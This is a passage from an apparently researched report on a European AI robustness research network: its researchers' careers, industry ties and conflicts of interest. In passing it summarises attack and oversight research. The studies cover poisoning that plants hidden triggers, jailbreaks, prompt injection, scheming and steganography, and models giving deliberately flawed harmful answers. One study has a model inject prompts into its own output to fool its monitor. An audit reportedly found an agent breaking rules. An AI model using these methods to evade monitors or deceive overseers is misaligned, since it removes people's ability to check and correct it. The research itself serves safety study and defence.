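OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce Zurich offices until December 2024, five years after the first version of Square Attack. Blick's *«Nahe am See»* reported that OpenAI had hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai from Google DeepMind to lead its office. All three already worked in Zurich, and Beyer said he never wanted to leave the city. OpenAI was therefore partly following talent that Google had gathered there.

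Closeness to ETH graduates also attracts large technology companies to Zurich, according to Swissinfo's *Bezos AI firm ‘Project Prometheus’ opening Zurich office*. This suggests that the universities helped to bring in the offices more than the other way round. But the attraction is ETH's graduates in general, and none of these reports mentions robustness research as a reason for choosing Zurich.

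Once open, the offices can help the universities recruit, because researchers may be more willing to move to Zurich if there are other good jobs nearby, including for a partner. But those jobs can also draw people out of academic research. Anthropic had about 20 employees in Zurich in November 2026 and had rented space for 150, according to Blick's *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich*. Earlier that year it had advertised salaries there of 280,000 to 680,000 francs for AI engineers and researchers, while the average AI engineer in Switzerland earns about 113,600.

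Blick also reported that seven of the twelve former doctoral students of the ETH AI Center whose careers are public had joined American technology companies. The sample is small, and the centre covers every kind of AI. If robustness specialists make similar choices, they could leave ETH's groups but stay in Zurich, and a count of university researchers would then understate how many specialists live in the city.

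### Did the network attract talent, or did money create it?

In 2018, funding for a chair brought Hein to Tübingen, before there was a network to attract anyone. Hein's and Flammarion's groups later began collaborating because Andriushchenko chose to do his doctorate in Lausanne. No large grant for joint work seems to have prompted this. The two groups' results made the researchers well known, which helped them win later grants and posts.

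When the ELLIS Institute Tübingen was recruiting in 2025, the researchers already there probably helped attract Andriushchenko, because they were former colleagues, and Abdelnabi, because they worked on closely related problems. Both needed a post to come, but other institutions could have offered them posts too.

This account explains Flammarion's and Tramèr's appointments less well. EPFL and ETH hire across all of computer science and have large public budgets, so they might have employed both even if nobody in Tübingen had worked on robustness. The two researchers' groups joined the network through the people they later hired and wrote papers with. The general strength of the two Swiss institutes is a more likely reason for the appointments, and the ELLIS awards and the company offices also reflect that strength.

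If posts matter more than grants, the concentration could change quickly. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's terms last six years, so Andriushchenko's and Abdelnabi's posts would both come up for renewal in 2031. If either left, the network would lose one of its eight groups.

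## Where do the network's researchers go next, and how close are they to AI companies?

Doctoral students and postdocs regularly leave the network's groups, and some join the companies whose models those groups attack. Others intern at such companies for a few months. Some researchers test models for a company or a government while keeping their university posts. Companies also run the network's benchmarks on their own models, and they can do this without contacting the researchers who wrote them. An employee depends on a company far more than a researcher whose benchmark the company has downloaded, so counting these ties together would make the network look closer to industry than it is.

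### Who has gone where?

The most useful record is the University of Tübingen's, which lists five researchers who left Hein's group between 2022 and 2025. David Stutz, whom Hein supervised jointly with Bernt Schiele, is at Google DeepMind. Maximilian Augustin is at Mistral AI, a French company that trains large language models. Alexander Meinke is at Apollo Research, and Croce is a professor in Finland. Julian Bitterwolf is "in stealth mode", which usually means working on an unannounced start-up. One of the five is at a frontier lab, or two if Mistral counts.

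Another 14 researchers left the group between 2009 and 2020. Six of them now work at universities, two at Amazon Web Services, one at DeepMind and one at Stability AI. The recent leavers seem more drawn to AI companies, but they are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the university lists people's current jobs, and the earlier leavers have had more time to become professors or change employers.

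Companies seem to hire from this group after the doctorate rather than before it. Of Hein's 29 former master's students, 24 went on to a doctorate, and none took a first job at a frontier lab.

Tramèr's group is younger. His CV lists nine members, with an arrow from Javier Rando's name to Anthropic. Debenedetti, another member, joined a start-up, the AI Sequrity Company, while finishing his doctorate. EPFL names four doctoral graduates of Flammarion's lab (Andriushchenko, Scott Pesme, Maria-Luiza Vladarean and Aditya Varre) but doesn't give their later employers.

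Most people who leave Vechev's SRI Lab become founders or academics. The lab's *Current Thesis Students and Interns* page, which also covers former members, lists 19 past doctoral students and postdocs, none of them at a frontier lab.

| Group | People counted | At a frontier lab | In academic research | Other known destinations | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hein | 5 researchers who left in 2022–2025 | 1 | 1 | Mistral AI, Apollo Research | 1 |
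| Tramèr | 2 of 9 listed members, who have taken outside jobs | 1 | 0 | AI Sequrity Company | 0 |
| Flammarion | 4 doctoral graduates | 0 known | 1 | None | 3 |
| Vechev | 19 past doctoral students and postdocs | 0 | 7 | 8 founders, 4 in other jobs | 0 |

Without Vechev's lab, the table covers 11 people, two of them at frontier labs. If all four people with unknown destinations also went to frontier labs, the number would be six, so the share could be anywhere from 18% to 55%. That range doesn't account for the question of whether Mistral counts as a frontier lab. The lists and homepages date from different months between January and September 2026, so some of these people may have moved again.

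Brendel's group is missing from the table because it has no usable list of alumni. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen has a heading for them, but no names under it. At least three people who studied or worked with Brendel are now at DeepMind: Roland Zimmermann, Robert Geirhos and Thaddäus Wiedemer. We can't estimate from these three what share of the group's alumni go there, because DeepMind researchers have public profiles and are easy to find, while a former student who went to an insurance company probably wouldn't turn up in the same search.

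Alumni pages have a similar bias. A group has more reason to update its page when a member joins DeepMind than when a member gives up research, and people who left without a degree may never appear. The pages also go out of date. SRI Lab lists Mislav Balunović as chief technology officer of the start-up Invariant Labs, but the company gave that title to Luca Beurer-Kellner.

### Do the skills carry over?

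Zimmermann moved from Tübingen to DeepMind, and from testing image classifiers to testing whether language models might deceive people. With Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini, he had developed the check that plants adversarial examples in a network to see whether an attack can find them. According to *Roland Zimmermann*, a profile from MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, he now works on evaluating and preventing scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it.

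Roland S. Zimmermann's 2025 papers include *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* and *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, according to his bibliography. Steganography means hiding a message inside text that looks ordinary. If a test finds no scheming, either the model isn't scheming or the test can't detect it. Weak attacks posed the same problem in earlier robustness research, since a model could withstand them without being robust.

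He also trained in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. ML Anthology lists several of his papers on it from 2023 and 2024, and this work may have been just as useful to DeepMind as his work on robustness.

Rando's work changed less. As Tramèr's student, he showed how a dishonest rater could plant hidden triggers in a language model, then studied the same danger in pre-training, when a model first learns from huge amounts of text. On his homepage, *Javier Rando*, he lists data poisoning first among the subjects he is thinking about at Anthropic. The others are large-scale red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), the offensive abilities of language models, and the security of agents.

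A bibliography of Javier Rando's work lists his October 2025 paper *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The result described in the title matters a good deal to a company training large models. If an attacker had to corrupt 0.1% of the training texts, they would need 10,000 bad texts for a model trained on 10 million, but 10 million for one trained on 10 billion, which few attackers could manage. If the number needed stays about the same, 10,000 would be enough for either model, and a larger training set gives little protection.

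Geirhos and Wiedemer also use what they learned in Tübingen, but not mainly for safety. Geirhos was a postdoc with Brendel and Felix Wichmann until June 2022 and then joined Google Brain in Toronto, according to the University of Tübingen's *Neural Information Processing*. He had studied why classifiers process visual information differently from people. On his homepage, he now describes his focus as "solving visual intelligence" with video models such as Google's Veo 3. Wiedemer, in *Thaddäus Wiedemer*, describes a doctorate on robust representations followed by research on how video models can improve visual reasoning.

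This is research on making models more capable, so not all of DeepMind's hires from Tübingen count as a gain for AI safety. Robustness researchers can also change subject without joining a company. In his 2025 talk, Andriushchenko described a doctorate on robustness and generalisation, then two years on the safety of language models, and he made that change at universities.

### Internships

At least five junior researchers from the network have interned at large AI companies or arranged to do so. Geirhos interned at Meta in 2021 and Rando in summer 2024. Debenedetti interned at Meta and was a student researcher at Google. Wiedemer interned at DeepMind in Toronto in 2025 and then took a job at its Zurich office. Panfilov announced in *Alexander Panfilov* that he would start an internship at Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2026. None of the groups publishes a full list of interns, so the share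 of students who intern at these companies is unknown.

Of the five, only Wiedemer is known to have taken a job at the company where he interned. Rando went from Meta to Anthropic, and Debenedetti went to a start-up.

Former members of the groups sometimes help later students get research experience with AI companies. Geirhos was one of Wiedemer's two mentors at DeepMind. Zimmermann was one of four mentors in the DeepMind part of MATS that Panfilov joined. The plan there was to attack detectors that check a model's internals for signs of misbehaviour.

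Internships can also produce papers for the university group. Rando marks three of his papers as work done at Meta, and Tramèr co-wrote two of them. One is the study of poisoning during pre-training, and the other is about images that jailbreak models that read both images and text. The third, without Tramèr, presents Llama Guard 3 Vision, one of Meta's safety filters, so an intern may work on both attacks and a company's defences in one summer.

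### Testing for companies and governments

Companies also ask outside researchers to attack their models. Rando joined OpenAI's Red Teaming Network as an independent contractor in January 2024, during his doctorate, according to his *CV*, which gives his full surname, Rando Ramirez. Andriushchenko has done red-teaming for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Foresight Institute's *Maksym Andriushchenko*. Neither source states what the researchers found, how much time they spent or whether they were free to publish.

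The Foresight Institute adds, in Andriushchenko's own biography, that DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have used benchmarks he co-wrote. The biography doesn't name the benchmarks or explain how each organisation used them. A benchmark's designers would have some influence over a company that used it to decide whether to release a model, but none over a company that ran it once and put the score in a report.

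Nobody in the alumni lists is known to work at a government safety institute. The only government employee among Hein's 19 former researchers is Moritz Gerlach, who left in 2015 and is at the German research ministry. Safety institutes may have hired some of the people whose employers are unknown, or some of Brendel's former students. But the known ties to these institutes come from joint work by people who kept their academic posts.

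The main example is AgentHarm, a benchmark that Andriushchenko built with researchers at the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. MATS's *Maksym Andriushchenko* lists both among the organisations he has worked with. AgentHarm tests whether an AI agent will carry out a harmful task for its user. AgentDojo covers the case where the user is honest and someone else has planted the harmful instruction in a document.

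The difference affects which defences appear effective. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injections, notes that AgentHarm measures how harmful the agent's completed task is rather than whether an injection succeeded. A program that searches documents for hidden instructions could do well on AgentDojo but be useless when a user openly asks an agent to commit fraud. Openly harmful requests may matter more to a government that wants to know what criminals could do with an agent.

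Andriushchenko also led a chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the risks of advanced AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In that role he helped inform governments about the research, but he didn't test AI systems for them. One person's role is also weak evidence that the network as a whole supplies safety institutes with staff.

### Start-ups from the Zurich labs

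Eight of 19 former members of SRI Lab started or helped start companies, a far larger share than has gone to frontier labs. Two are founders of LatticeFlow, two of NetFabric, two of LogicStar, one of Invariant Labs and one of anarchy.ai. Founding a company appears to be a common route for Vechev's students who want to leave the university.

Of the companies linked to the network, Invariant Labs, an agent security company that Vechev and Tramèr advised, is the closest to the network's subject. Marc Fischer was its chief executive, according to the company, and Tramèr lists himself on his CV as a co-founder from 2024. Snyk, which sells software security tools, later bought Invariant. Veselin Raychev, another of Vechev's former students, had already been Snyk's head of AI.

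The purchase brought people who had studied attacks on agents into a company with customers to protect. Founders can keep their ties with the universities after selling a start-up, as Beurer-Kellner did by working on Skill-Inject.

In spring 2026 Debenedetti was a research scientist at the AI Sequrity Company, a start-up that sold protection against prompt injection. His colleagues there included Ilia Shumailov, formerly of DeepMind and a co-author of CaMeL. The company has since announced that it is winding down, without giving a reason.

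Brendel has a start-up too. He co-founded Layer7 AI, a machine learning company, according to Cyber Valley's *Wieland Brendel neuer Forschungsgruppenleiter*.

### Can researchers judge companies they depend on?

Tramèr has several ties to AI companies. Before starting at ETH, he spent a year as a visitor at Google, hosted by Andreas Terzis, who later co-authored CaMeL. In 2024 he co-founded Invariant and received research awards from Amazon and Google, as well as a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which several frontier labs helped set up. One of his students now works at Anthropic. His lab also publishes attacks on the products of companies like these.

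Such ties could make a group go easier on AI companies than it should, even if nobody falsifies anything. A student who hopes for a job at a company might choose to attack a competitor's model instead of that company's. A professor might soften a paper's title or agree to a long delay before publication. Someone who tests a model under a confidentiality agreement might find a serious flaw and be unable to tell anyone outside the company. Outsiders can't see these decisions, and researchers may make them without noticing.

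Invariant raises the opposite problem, since a company that sells protection for agents gains when people believe agents are easy to attack. Four of AgentDojo's six authors, Balunović, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Tramèr, had roles at Invariant. Anyone can rerun the benchmark, which gives some protection against bias. The later finding that its original attacks fail against GPT-5.5 is also unlikely to help a company sell defences.

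The reply to the first worry is that researchers can't do the work without contact with companies. This is clearly right for some questions. Testing whether poisoned text still affects a model after all its later training requires pre-training models on poisoned text, which is expensive. Rando did that research at Meta.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), by Panfilov, Geiping, Andriushchenko, Tramèr's student Kristina Nikolić and others, provides another argument for access. Some frontier models responded to harmful requests with answers that sounded dangerous but contained deliberate mistakes. Every monitor the team tried that judged only the text mistook these answers for real jailbreaks. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal signals, reliably detected them. Only a closed model's developer, or someone it trusts,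 has access to those signals, so an outsider could report that the model gives out weapons instructions when the instructions are useless.

Researchers may also need more access to companies' models. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov, Geiping, Andriushchenko and Paul Kassianik used language models as attackers and tested more than 500 attacker-target pairs. Attacks succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. If the same holds for people, human testers will find fewer and fewer weaknesses in newer models. They would need to attack with the strongest models, perhaps including ones that a company hasn't released.

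The argument is weaker for ordinary jailbreaks, because any customer can type a prompt into a chatbot, and researchers in Lausanne jailbroke Llama 2 using weights that Meta had released publicly. A company could also give a university group access to a model's internals without funding its research or hiring its students.

The network has published plenty of research that AI companies are unlikely to have welcomed. Tramèr's CV lists *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which won a best paper award at a leading conference in 2024. A production model is one that a company offers to customers. He, Rando and others also wrote *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, about recovering text that such models had memorised.

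Andriushchenko has tested models for Anthropic, but his PostTrainBench audit flagged Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for breaking the rules more often than any other agent. Panfilov published *Claudini* in the year he was due to start at Meta. One of its attacks succeeded every time against a model Meta had trained to resist prompt injections, compared with 56% of the time for the best earlier attack. Another, tested against an OpenAI safety model, succeeded on up to 40% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, compared with at most 10% for earlier attacks.

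The groups also attacked the companies' methods of supervision. Panfilov and Mikhail Terekhov, a student of Flammarion's, shared first authorship of a 2025 paper with others on AI control, an approach in which a trusted model monitors a more capable one that might misbehave. They had the capable model put prompt injections aimed at the monitor into its own output. Frontier models using this attack consistently got past a range of monitors and completed harmful tasks. One recent protocol made the attack more effective because it asked the model for new versions of a suspicious answer, which gave the model several more chances to fool the monitor.

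Some of their results have been more favorable to companies. Hein, Geiping, Panfilov and others compared jailbreaks by a common standard, how likely their wording was to occur in normal text, and found that attacks on modern models succeeded less often than earlier papers had reported. Since the researchers published both kinds of result, they were probably not trying only to please companies or only to alarm the public.

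This record is good evidence that company ties don't keep the groups quiet. It can't rule out subtler effects, because it doesn't include papers that were abandoned. A fairer test would compare how groups with and without ties to a company rate the same model. Until somebody does that, the most useful safeguard is to release the code and data so that people with other employers can check the results, as these groups already do for much of their work.

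### Is this a brain drain?

When a researcher leaves a university group for a company, the group loses someone who could have supervised students, even if the company does good safety work. The public may also lose papers, since a company can keep its findings private.

Researchers who join AI companies do not always leave Europe. Geirhos first moved from Tübingen to Toronto, where Google Research's page *Robert Geirhos* still lists him, but his own homepage now lists Zurich. Wiedemer also joined DeepMind in Zurich. Both work for an American company, but in Zurich they can still meet ETH researchers, and a European university might perhaps hire them later. Apollo and Mistral are European. Croce left the three cities but stayed in academic research.

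Researchers who join companies can keep teaching. Rando takes on fellows from MATS and from Anthropic's programme. Their projects will fit Anthropic's interests more closely than a doctorate would have to, but he still passes on his skills to new people.

ELLIS has mixed aims for young researchers' careers. In its *Annual Report 2025*, it describes its mission as securing Europe's long-term sovereignty and competitiveness in AI, and it wants young researchers to remain "embedded in the European research landscape". But in October 2026, it held a career event in Tübingen for up to 50 late-stage doctoral students and postdocs, where it presented frontier AI companies as a possible next step, alongside academia and start-ups.

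This isn't necessarily a contradiction, since students will hear from the companies anyway, and an event with both professors and founders may persuade some students to stay. ELLIS has also helped make start-ups a stronger option. The Copenhagen conference it supported in December 2025 had a "Startup Village" and featured a 125-million-euro programme for new European AI companies. Starting a company was already the most common choice for students in Vechev's lab.
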